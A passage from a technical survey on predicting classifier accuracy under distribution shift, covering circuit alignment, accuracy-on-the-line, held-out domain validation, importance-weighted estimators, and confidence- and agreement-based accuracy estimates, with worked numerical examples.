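The table has no row for validation accuracy, the comparison a developer most needs. Within one training run, accuracy usually rises on both source and shifted images as the network learns. Anything else that changes steadily during training, including the number of epochs completed, would therefore correlate strongly with shifted accuracy. A correlation of −0.88 across checkpoints could mean that torsion detects robustness, or only that it distinguishes early from late checkpoints. The shuffling tests don't separate these explanations, since a network that arranges its classes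 well also tends to be accurate on the source. Researchers would have to compare checkpoints with equal validation accuracy to separate them.

Hazratian and Zia present their combined score as a way to rank checkpoints within a run, not to compare unrelated models. They found that simpler class structure went with higher accuracy on altered images of the same classes, whereas Chou and colleagues found that lower-dimensional clouds went with lower accuracy on new classes. These results don't contradict each other, because the two papers define simplicity differently, but they do show that simpler representations don't generalize better under every shift.

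### Comparing circuits

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) examine which parts of a network produce its predictions. A circuit is a small subset of the network's neurons and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour, here predicting one class on one kind of image. If a network recognises dogs in photographs and sketches with the same circuit, it may also recognise them in a new style.

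For two kinds of image, the circuit alignment score is

$$\text{CAS}=\frac1c\sum_{i}S_{ii}-\frac1{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij},$$

where $c$ is the number of classes and $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ on one kind of image and the circuit for class $j$ on the other. If circuits for the same class have an average similarity of 0.8 and circuits for different classes 0.3, the score is 0.5. It falls if a class's circuit changes between the two kinds of image, or if the circuits of different classes start to resemble each other.

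Banerjee and colleagues tested 48 networks on PACS, a collection of images of seven classes in four styles. The networks combined four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularization. Each test left one style out of training. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on that style was 0.88. Three older measures, which compare activations inside a network instead of its circuits, had correlations of 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14.

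Those baselines are fairly weak because they measure how similar two sets of activations are and weren't designed to predict accuracy. The main comparison doesn't include validation accuracy on the training styles, which might have ranked many of the 48 networks correctly. The networks range from a simple fully connected network to a vision transformer, so they probably differ a lot in ordinary accuracy too.

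Calculating the score takes images of at least two kinds, because each circuit is specific to a class and a kind of image, although the paper describes the score as a prediction from the weights alone. With PACS, a developer could compare the three training styles with each other without using the fourth. A hospital with slides from only one laboratory could not make such a comparison.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove a guarantee about rankings. Suppose two networks differ in average score by $m$ over all possible kinds of image, and the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from one kind to another. With $M$ randomly drawn kinds, the chance of ranking the two networks in the wrong order is at most

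$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ equals $m$, three kinds of image give a bound of 33%, and a developer would need 20 to lower it to 5%. The paper's largest benchmark has six kinds. The bound also assumes that the kinds are drawn at random from the population the model will be used on, which is rarely true of the hospitals or laboratories that happen to supply training data.

Even with unlimited data, this guarantee covers only the ranking by circuit score. To connect that ranking with accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a network with higher average accuracy over all kinds of image always has a higher average score. They support this assumption with the correlation of 0.88, but some pairs of networks are still in the wrong order at that level of correlation. They also prove that a network with perfect accuracy on every kind of image must have stable and distinct circuits,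 but this result doesn't determine the order of two imperfect networks.

Their argument against older measures has a similar gap. They point out that two networks can have the same activations but different circuits, so a measure of activations can't distinguish them. This matters if the networks make the same predictions on source images but different predictions on others. But if the networks make the same predictions on every possible image, they are equally accurate on any target, and a score that ranks one above the other is wrong.

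## Held-out accuracy and held-out domains as predictors

Developers who hold out some source data can use the model's accuracy on it to predict accuracy on the target data. Chou and colleagues found that source accuracy was a better predictor than their geometric measures on corrupted images. Under some shifts, source accuracy can predict target accuracy to within about a percentage point, but under others the two are uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

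### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on source test data and on shifted test data, and plotted one against the other. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line after a probit transform of both accuracies. The probit of an accuracy $a$, written $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $a$. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for 97.7%, so it stretches the scale near 100%. The line has a slope $s$ and an offset $c$:

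$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})=s\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})+c.$$

Suppose a hospital has tested two models on its own labelled images, and the developer wants a forecast for a third.

| | Source accuracy | Its probit | Probit of target accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, measured | 80% | 0.84 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Second model, measured | 95% | 1.64 | 0.84 | 80% |
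| Third model, forecast | 98% | 2.05 | 1.14 | 87% |

The line through the first two models' probit-transformed accuracies has a slope of about 0.73 and an offset of about −0.36. For the third model, it predicts a probit of 1.14, or an accuracy of 87%. A line through the untransformed accuracies would have predicted 84%.

Real fits use many more models. The share of variation that the line explained ($R^2$) was 0.997 for a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.996 for a similar remake of the ImageNet test set and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog. Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or training it on less data moved it along the line but not away from it. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for models trained in the ordinary way on source data, the forecast is accurate to within one percentage point on shifts like the two remakes.

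To fit the line, someone has to label target data and test several models on them. A developer who has those labels could measure the third model's accuracy directly. The line is more useful when someone else holds the labels and has published only the accuracies, or when the developer wants to know how much a future gain in source accuracy would raise target accuracy. A line fitted at one hospital may not apply at another. Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a line under similar shifts, but its slope and offset may differ. If the offset at the second hospital were lower by 0.3, the third model's accuracy there would be 80% instead of 87%.

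The line may also differ between groups of models. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, and the fit was poor for those trained from scratch ($R^2$ of 0.54). Without target data, a developer can use the phenomenon only to rank models. If the slope is positive, the model with the highest source accuracy also has the highest target accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates the line from unlabelled target inputs.

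### Two settings in which theory predicts a line

A simple model of the data explains why the probit appears. Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes are normally distributed around $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weight vector $w$ has length 1 then has accuracy $\Phi(w\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

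$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,w\cdot\Delta.$$

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With 10,000 dimensions, $w\cdot\Delta$ is typically about 0.01, so the last term is close to zero and all linear classifiers lie close to one line.

The argument requires that the direction of the shift be unrelated to the classifier and that the shape of the noise stay the same. Miller and colleagues tested the second condition. $R^2$ was 0.44 when they added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

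Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, proved that a line also exists for random feature models, in which only the output weights are trained. They assume that the inputs are normally distributed with different covariances in the source and target, and that the outputs are the same noisy linear function of the inputs in both. The proof applies in the limit where the numbers of training examples, input dimensions and random features all grow in proportion.

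With $n$ training examples, $k>n$ features and no penalty on the weights, their formulas for the expected squared error reduce to

$$E_S=A_S+B_S\,\frac{n}{k-n},\qquad E_T=A_T+B_T\,\frac{n}{k-n}$$

on the source and the target. The constants $A$ and $B$ depend on the data and the activation function, but not on $k$. Adding features therefore lowers both errors through the same factor, $n/(k-n)$. Eliminating this factor gives a straight line:

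$$E_T=\Big(A_T-\frac{B_T}{B_S}A_S\Big)+\frac{B_T}{B_S}\,E_S.$$

If a shift moves variance towards directions in which the training inputs varied little, but keeps the overall variance of the inputs the same, the slope of target error against source error is at least 1. Each reduction in source error then brings at least as large a reduction in target error.

This line is in squared error rather than probit accuracy, and it connects models that differ only in their number of features. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the line stays nearly straight with a small penalty on the weights, but that the relation is far from linear when there are fewer features than examples. With infinitely many features and equal overall variance, the penalty that minimizes source error also minimizes target error, so it can be chosen using only held-out source data. With fewer features than examples, the best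 penalty under a hard shift can be much larger than the one chosen using source data.

### Reversed lines

The tumour task is one of the exceptions in *Accuracy on the Line*. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance level) and 95% at the new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse correlation within this scatter. They took ten networks trained on the task with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, longer retraining raised source accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. When they pooled all ten networks and plotted only the classifiers retrained for ten epochs, the correlation disappeared and the points formed a vertical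 band. Earlier studies had sampled models similarly, which may be why they found no inverse correlation.

The source accuracies in this experiment covered a narrow range, and the trend was obvious only after Teney and colleagues added classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another. Among those classifiers, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with source accuracy and then fell. Ordinary training methods also produced reversals to some extent on four of five other datasets. For a classifier of research papers tested on a later period and a classifier of birds tested against misleading backgrounds, the epoch with the best source accuracy was not the one with the best target accuracy.

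A reversal is possible whenever a feature helps on the source and misleads on the target, like the stain in the two-feature example. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe how noisy data can also cause a reversal. A model flexible enough to fit wrongly labelled examples may do so by using nuisance features, which have little to do with the right answer. This may raise the error only slightly on the source but a lot on a target where those features vary differently. Sanyal and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's target error must be large under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features.

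### Do the benchmarks favour the line?

The line's success on so many datasets could mean that misleading features are rare in practice, or that the datasets lack them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second explanation. If a benchmark's shift leaves the misleading features as useful as before, a model that relies on them loses no accuracy, and the model with the highest source accuracy also does best on the shifted data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem using photographs of cows on pasture and camels on sand. A test set of new cows on new pastures would probably produce a line, but a test set of cows on sand might not. Counting the benchmarks with a line is therefore a poor way to estimate how often one will hold after deployment,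 though the argument doesn't show which kind of shift a given developer will face.

Averaging can also hide a reversal inside a dataset whose overall results fit the line. Suppose model B has higher source accuracy than model A. On 60% of the target images, B is right 90% of the time and A 80%. On the other 40%, B is right 60% of the time and A 70%. Overall, B scores 78% and A 76%, which agrees with the line even though B does worse on 40% of the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in widely used benchmarks and found coherent groups of images, sometimes more than half of the shifted test set, on which higher source accuracy predicted lower target accuracy. Because they searched for subsets with this property, finding some is less surprising than how large the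 subsets are and that the images in them have something in common.

### Models with similar source accuracy

Even if source accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy are linearly related, the relationship may not help a developer choose between models with similar source accuracy. If models scatter around the line by a percentage point, source accuracy can predict which of two models will generalize better when they score 80% and 95%, but not when they score 81.0% and 81.3%.

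*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 vision transformers, 1,000 from each of three size classes, on eight shifted versions of ImageNet. Within a size class, accuracy varied by only 0.6 to 2.3 points on ordinary ImageNet, but by 8 to 10 points on a set of difficult computer-generated images. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet predicted the ranking poorly on most of the shifted sets, and best on the one with the mildest shift. The architectures in each size class took their weights from a single large network, so the results may not carry over exactly to networks that are trained separately.

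Ho and colleagues also tested seven formulas that rank architectures before training. None predicted accuracy on shifted data as well as the number of parameters did. Parameter count had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with that accuracy, which corresponds to ordering about 68% of pairs of architectures correctly, ignoring ties.

### A change in where the positive cases come from

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied text classifiers trained on documents from two places, such as clinical notes from two sites. In training, about 20% of the documents from one place and 80% of those from the other were positive, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising where a document came from. In the shifted test, the two rates were swapped. Across five random seeds on each of three datasets, worst-group accuracy on source data did not reliably predict worst-group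 accuracy after the swap. Five seeds are too few to rule out a relation, particularly when their source accuracies are close together.

The strength of the shift was a much better predictor. Tan and colleagues varied the two rates step by step, and the worst-group accuracy of their classifiers was roughly linear in the logarithm of the ratio between the rates, with an $R^2$ of 0.86 to 0.97. This probably follows almost directly from how accuracy is calculated. If only the mix of places and labels changes, a fixed classifier keeps the same error rate for each combination of place and label. A developer can therefore measure these error rates on held-out source data and calculate the accuracy for any new mix. The developer still has to predict the mix, which involves labels, and the calculation fails if the documents change as well.

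### Holding out a whole domain

A developer with data from several hospitals can test for such failures directly, by training at some hospitals and measuring accuracy at another. Researchers call each hospital, camera, drawing style or period a domain. Blocked cross-validation keeps related examples, such as one patient's images, in the same group, and leave-one-domain-out cross-validation makes each domain a group. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, describes how to use it to choose a model's settings:

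1. For one combination of settings, train a separate model for each domain, leaving that domain out.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on the domain it did not train on, and average the results.
3. Repeat this for the other combinations and keep the one with the highest average.
4. Retrain with those settings on all the domains.

The average accuracy across held-out domains estimates accuracy on a new domain, provided that the new domain comes from the same population as the old ones. Like ordinary cross-validation, it usually underestimates accuracy slightly. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) notes that most theory on the subject follows a formalization by Blanchard and colleagues, which treats domains as random draws from a population, while some later work considers the worst possible new domain instead.

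Held-out-domain accuracy can depend heavily on which domains are chosen. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) discusses a dataset of coloured digits in which the correlation between colour and label is strongly positive in two domains and strongly negative in a third. Standard methods did well on the first two and badly on the third. Adding another domain with a positive correlation hardly changed this, but adding one with a negative correlation brought the accuracy on the worst domain close to the typical accuracy. A developer whose domains all had positive correlations could hold out each in turn and get a high score every time, without learning how the model performs when the correlation is reversed.

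When the domains are time periods, the test data should come after the training data, because a model trained on later years to predict earlier ones has information it would lack after deployment. *Accuracy on the Line* trains models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tests them on images from 2016 to 2018. Source accuracy predicted accuracy in the later period well ($R^2$ of 0.98), even though the later figure covered only the worst-performing region of the world. A developer who expects to use a model for three years should test it on data up to three years newer than its training data, since testing on the following month would probably give too favourable an estimate.

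### Few domains, noisy estimates

If accuracy varies between domains with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the average over $d$ independent domains has a standard error of about $\tau/\sqrt d$, however many images each domain contains. With $\tau=10$ points, four hospitals give a standard error of 5 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take 100 hospitals. Even then, accuracy at a new hospital would typically differ from the average by about 10 points.

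PACS, the collection of images in four styles, shows how large the variation can be. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier on each style when the other three supplied the training data:

| Style left out | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Art | 66.0% | 66.2% |
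| Cartoons | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Sketches | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Average | 62.2% | 62.2% |

The standard deviation of accuracy between styles is about 24 points, so the average has a standard error of about 12. If we treat the four styles as independent draws, a 95% interval for average accuracy on new styles runs from about 24% to 100%, so the average is almost useless for predicting accuracy on a fifth style.

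Comparing two methods is much easier, because a hard style lowers both scores. In the table, invariant risk minimization, which is designed to find features that work equally well in every domain, always scores within 0.2 points of ordinary training. A developer can therefore use these four domains to compare candidates fairly precisely for similar styles, but will still have little idea how accurate the best one will be in a new domain.

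### What Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found

By 2020, researchers had proposed many training methods for unfamiliar domains, but often compared them under different conditions and without saying how they had chosen the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test bed, DomainBed, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the specialized methods. They distinguish three rules for choosing settings:

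- Pooled validation holds out some examples from every training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation follows the procedure above.
- Oracle selection uses labelled data from the target domain.

The rule used to choose a method's settings can make the method look like an advance. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observed specialized methods losing most of their advantage on the coloured digits when researchers could no longer use the test domain to choose settings.

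Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates deployment more closely than pooled validation, but it doesn't necessarily choose better. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) lists target accuracies under both rules for DomainNet, a larger collection of images in several styles:

| Training method | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.2% | 40.6% |
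| CORAL | 41.8% | 41.1% |
| DANN | 41.8% | 38.2% |
| MMD | 39.4% | 23.4% |

The last three methods push the network to represent all domains alike. Pooled validation did better for all six methods with results under both rules, but most of the differences were small, and the result of 23.4% has an error of 9.4 points. One likely reason is that pooled validation averages over many examples from every domain, while the other rule depends on a few domain averages. The best settings for training on four domains may also differ from the best settings for five. Pooled validation also ranks models correctly when out-of-distribution accuracy closely tracks in-distribution accuracy. It should do worse when that relationship doesn't hold, as on the tumour task.

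Leave-one-domain-out validation also takes more computation. With four domains and 20 combinations of settings, it needs 80 training runs and one final run, while pooled validation needs 20. To estimate how well the whole procedure works, the developer has to exclude another domain from selection and test on it at the end. The clinical study considers a compromise that needs fewer runs, in which one fixed environment is used only to choose settings.

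Later results mostly agree with the 2020 finding. In the 2026 comparison on PACS and two similar collections, invariant risk minimization and ordinary training had average accuracies within half a point of each other, although the paper reports gains of 2 to 4 points for its own method. Tan and colleagues found that average worst-group accuracy after the swap was 57% for ordinary training and 56% to 62% for fifteen specialized methods. Balancing the training data so that both places had the same share of positive documents gave 64% to 65%. Choosing a better moment to stop ordinary training would not have solved the problem, because even an oracle's choice would have left accuracy after the swap far below its source level.

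Pretraining makes all these tests harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task doesn't cover pretrained weights, which may already contain information about the test domain. A network pretrained on millions of photographs has an advantage when photographs are the held-out style, and its score may poorly predict its performance on a style that is also missing from the pretraining data. The developer has to know what the pretraining data contained to hold out a domain properly.

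## Predictions that use unlabelled deployment inputs

Held-out domains are proxies for the deployment domain. A developer who can get inputs from the deployment domain itself, even without labels, can make two further kinds of estimate. One reweights the labelled source examples to resemble the deployment inputs, and the same weights can correct the information criteria. The other runs the trained model on the deployment inputs and estimates its accuracy from outputs such as its confidence scores or how often several models make the same prediction.

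### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the relation $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in the source and the target, so the expected loss on the target is

$$R_T(f)=\iint \ell(f(x),y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p_T(x)\,dy\,dx.$$

Multiplying and dividing by $p_S(x)$ turns this into an average over the source:

$$R_T(f)=\mathbb E_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

The ratio $w(x)$ is the importance weight. A developer who knows it can multiply the loss on each held-out source example by the example's weight and average the results, which requires no target labels.

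In the earlier two-feature example, cells and stain agreed on 99% of source patches but only half of target patches. Patches where they agree get a weight of 25/49.5, or about 0.5, and those where they disagree get 25/0.5, or 50. Among 1,000 held-out source patches, model B, which relies on stain, makes about ten errors, all on patches where the features disagree. Its unweighted error rate is 1%, but its weighted error rate is $10\times50/1000$, or 50%, which is its true error rate on the target.

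The derivation assumes that $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same and that the source contains examples wherever the target does. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Kimura and Hino, 2023) includes the second condition in its definition of covariate shift. If cells and stain always agree in the source, half of the target patches have no counterpart there, and model B's weighted error is zero. The true weights would then average 0.5 instead of 1, which would be a warning sign unless the developer rescales them to average 1.

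### Weighted information criteria

Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed an information criterion for covariate shift in 2000. In the version that Kimura and Hino give, divided by $2n$ to match the per-example scale used here, it is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\hat\theta)+\frac1n\operatorname{Tr}\big(JH^{-1}\big).$$

The first term is the weighted training loss, and the trace corrects for its optimism. The modeller may fit the model with different weights, $v(x)$, from the weights $w(x)$ in the score. If $g$ is the gradient of one example's log-likelihood, then

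$$J=\mathbb E_S\big[w\,v\,gg^\top\big],\qquad H=-\mathbb E_S\big[v\,\nabla^2\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\big].$$

When all weights equal 1, this is Takeuchi's criterion.

Setting $v=w$ fits the model to the target distribution but makes the parameters depend heavily on a few examples. Shimodaira's compromise is $v=w^\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the modeller chooses the $\lambda$ with the lowest score. Suppose the inputs follow the two-feature example with 99% agreement, and the model, a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, is correct everywhere. The trace is 1 for an unweighted fit and about 25 for a fully weighted one. Full weighting therefore increases the penalty by as much as adding 24 parameters would, and it has no benefit here because both fits converge to the same mean.

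Weighting the fit helps when the model has the wrong form. Kimura and Hino fitted a straight line to data from a parabola, with the target inputs concentrated on one side. The mean squared error on the target was 160 with ordinary fitting, 34 with full weighting and 28 with weights chosen by the criterion from a more general family. They add that the criterion does not work for complicated nonparametric models.

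Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, extend WAIC in a similar way. The modeller multiplies each example's log-likelihood by $v(x_i)$, samples from the resulting posterior and computes

$$\text{PCIC}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\log\mathbb E_\theta\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\operatorname{Cov}_\theta\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta),\;v(x_i)\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big].$$

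The covariance in the penalty is between the quantity used to score the model and the quantity used to train it. When both are the ordinary log-likelihood, the covariance is a variance and PCIC equals WAIC. In the example with an unknown mean, the PCIC penalty with full weights is again about $25/n$.

PCIC needs only one set of posterior draws and no matrix inversion. Iba and Yano prove that, averaged over datasets, it matches the expected weighted loss with an error smaller than order $1/n$, for both regular and singular models. Their two covariate-shift tests are small, with 50 training examples and known weights. In one, they fitted a straight line to a wave and varied $\lambda$. PCIC stayed close to the actual loss on the target, but unweighted WAIC did not. In the other, they fitted a network with a single ReLU unit, and choosing $\lambda$ by PCIC gave an average loss close to that of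 the best $\lambda$.

Importance-weighted cross-validation is simpler. Its leave-one-out version is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f_{-i}(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $f_{-i}$ is the model trained without example $i$. Because that example played no part in training $f_{-i}$, its weighted loss equals the target loss of $f_{-i}$ on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for a model trained on $n-1$ examples, as Kimura and Hino show in their survey of importance weighting, and the same argument covers cross-validation with larger groups. It works for any loss and any kind of model. A developer with a trained network and a held-out set doesn't have to refit anything, because weighting the held-out losses is enough.

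### What the weights cost

The weighted estimate is right on average but much noisier than the unweighted one. In the two-feature example, the number of disagreements among 1,000 held-out patches has a standard deviation of about 3, and each disagreement adds 5 points to model B's estimated error. The weighted estimate therefore has a standard error of 16 points, compared with 0.3 points for the unweighted estimate.

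The effective sample size is a convenient summary of this loss of precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb E_S[w(x)^2]}.$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of labelled target examples that would give an equally precise estimate. For the 1,000 patches, it is about 40. The actual precision also depends on the losses, because a large weight does little harm on an example with almost no loss.

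Suppose the inputs are normal with variance 1, and their mean moves by $m$ between source and target. Then $w(x)=\exp(mx-m^2/2)$, the average of its square is $\exp(m^2)$, and

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,e^{-m^2}.$$

| Shift $m$, in standard deviations | Effective sample size from 10,000 examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,680 |
| 2 | 183 |
| 3 | 1 |

When the inputs have several independent dimensions, the squared shifts add up. With a shift of 0.3 in each of 100 dimensions, the source and target distributions still overlap by 88% in each dimension. But the squared shifts sum to $100\times0.09=9$, the same as for a single shift of 3, so 10,000 examples are again worth about one.

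Real images can differ far more than this. Zech and colleagues' network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of radiographs from the NIH and Mount Sinai. For two normal distributions with the same variance to be that easy to tell apart, their means must differ by about 6.2 standard deviations. At that distance, the developer would need about 40 quadrillion source examples to get an effective sample size of one.

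The effective sample size also shrinks when the source covers a narrower range than the target. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias*, study a shift of one standard deviation and find that the importance weights have finite variance only if the source's standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the target's. At 0.8 times, 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 230, compared with 3,680 when the two standard deviations are equal.

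The problem may not be visible in the sample. With a shift of 3, most of the variance of the weights comes from inputs about six standard deviations above the source mean, and fewer than one in 500 million source examples falls that far out. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none of them, so an effective sample size computed from the observed weights will be much too high.

Missing the rare, heavily weighted examples usually makes the estimate too low. If the developer in the two-feature example has only 100 held-out patches, there is a 37% chance that the features agree on all of them, in which case model B's weighted error is zero. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) found the same pattern in a simulation with one input and a source somewhat narrower than the target. The weighted loss was too low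 in most small samples, and a few large overestimates balanced this out on average. (The paper's abstract states the reverse.) The skew faded as the samples grew, but the simulated shift was mild.

Kouw and colleagues propose a correction that relies on the true weights averaging 1. If the weights in a sample average 1.3, the sample contains too many heavily weighted examples, and the weighted loss is probably too high. They subtract a multiple of the excess from the weighted loss, which multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the weights and the weighted losses. In the two-feature example, $\rho$ is 1 for model B, so the corrected estimate is exactly 50% as long as the sample contains at least one disagreement. In a simulated test, Kouw and colleagues used weighted cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularize a classifier. The correction made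 almost no difference on average, but it clearly improved the choice in the tenth of the datasets with the most variable weights.

So far we have assumed that the weights are known, but in practice the developer has to estimate them. One method is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, an input that the classifier rates as four times as likely to come from the target as from the source gets a weight of 4. As Kimura and Hino note in the survey, such estimates become much less accurate as the distributions move apart. Creating a chain of intermediate datasets and estimating the weights one small step at a time partly solves this problem. The developer can also base the weights on a few features instead of the whole image. This lowers their variance, but it assumes that the model is equally accurate on source and target images that share those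 features.

### Confidence on the target inputs

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) avoids estimating densities. Saurabh Garg and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, describe it alongside eleven similar scores. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled held-out source examples. Record its accuracy and its confidence in each answer, meaning the probability it gives to the class it chooses.
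2. Find a threshold such that the share of source examples with higher confidence equals the accuracy.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled target inputs. The share with confidence above the threshold is the predicted accuracy.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten source images right, and its confidence on the ten images is 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.75 has eight images above it, which matches the number the model got right. On ten target images, the model's confidence is 0.97, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.55. Five are above the threshold, so the predicted accuracy is 50%.

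A related method, difference of confidences, predicts accuracy by subtracting the drop in average confidence from the source accuracy. Here the average falls from 0.87 to 0.76, so the predicted accuracy is 69%. Using the average confidence directly as the prediction gives 76%. The three methods' predictions from the same outputs differ by up to 26 points because each method assumes a different relationship between confidence and accuracy after the shift.

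ATC sets its threshold so that the number of source examples below it equals the number of source errors, but the examples below it need not be the ones the model gets wrong. ATC then assumes that the two numbers are also equal on the target. Model B, which relies on stain, violates this assumption. If it is equally confident about every patch with a clear stain, ATC predicts about 99% accuracy on the target, but the true accuracy is 50%. Importance weights were right on average in the same case because they use the labels of the few source patches on which model B fails.

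Confidence alone also cannot show that a model predicts the same class for every input, so some scores include how widely the predictions spread over the classes. One such score is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, with one row per input and one column per class. Deng and colleagues scale it to be at most 1. With two classes, a model that confidently assigns half of the inputs to each scores 1, one that confidently assigns every input to the same class scores 0.71, and one that always gives each class a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5. This ranking is sensible when the target contains both classes in similar numbers, but if every target patch is a tumour, the score penalizes correct predictions.

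Deng and colleagues distinguish predicting how one model will do on several datasets from ranking several models on one dataset. They find that scores combining confidence and spread do best at both tasks, and that the nuclear norm is the most reliable, though such scores can work poorly when the classes are very unequal in size.

### Agreement between models

A developer with several models can also count how often they give the same answer. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Christina Baek and colleagues, builds on the straight line that often connects source and target accuracy. Baek and colleagues observed that when accuracies lie on such a line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and offset. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so the developer can fit the line as follows:

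1. For each pair of models, measure how often their answers match on source inputs and on target inputs.
2. Take the probit of both rates and fit a line through the pairs.
3. Put each model's source accuracy into the equation of that line to predict its target accuracy.

Suppose that one pair of models agrees on 80% of source images and 60% of target images, and a second pair agrees on 95% and 80%. These rates equal the accuracies in the earlier worked example, so they give the same line and the same forecast of 87% target accuracy for a model with 98% source accuracy, without any target labels. With only two pairs the fit would be very uncertain, so the method works best with many models.

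Disagreement between copies of a single network gives a more direct estimate of error. Yiding Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 that two copies trained with different random seeds disagree on new source data about as often as each is wrong. This follows if the copies are calibrated as a group. Suppose 90% of copies answer "tumour" for a certain kind of patch, and 90% of such patches are tumours. Two random copies then disagree with a probability of $2\times0.9\times0.1$, or 18%. A random copy is also wrong with a probability of 18%, because the correct label behaves like another copy's answer.

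This calibration can fail after a shift. If every copy relies on stain, the copies agree on the target patches and are wrong on the same half of them. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, and the copies shared a failure of this kind on pixelated images.

Poor calibration doesn't necessarily make a ranking worse, however. Yu and colleagues found much worse calibration on microscope images of cells from new experimental batches than on artistic versions of ImageNet pictures. Yet agreement ranked the models slightly better on the cell images, with a rank correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.93.

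### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Suppose a developer has labelled source data, unlabelled target inputs and a yes-or-no classifier. The classifier's accuracy on the target inputs could be 100% or 0%, depending on their correct labels. The developer's data are identical in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate for both and is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

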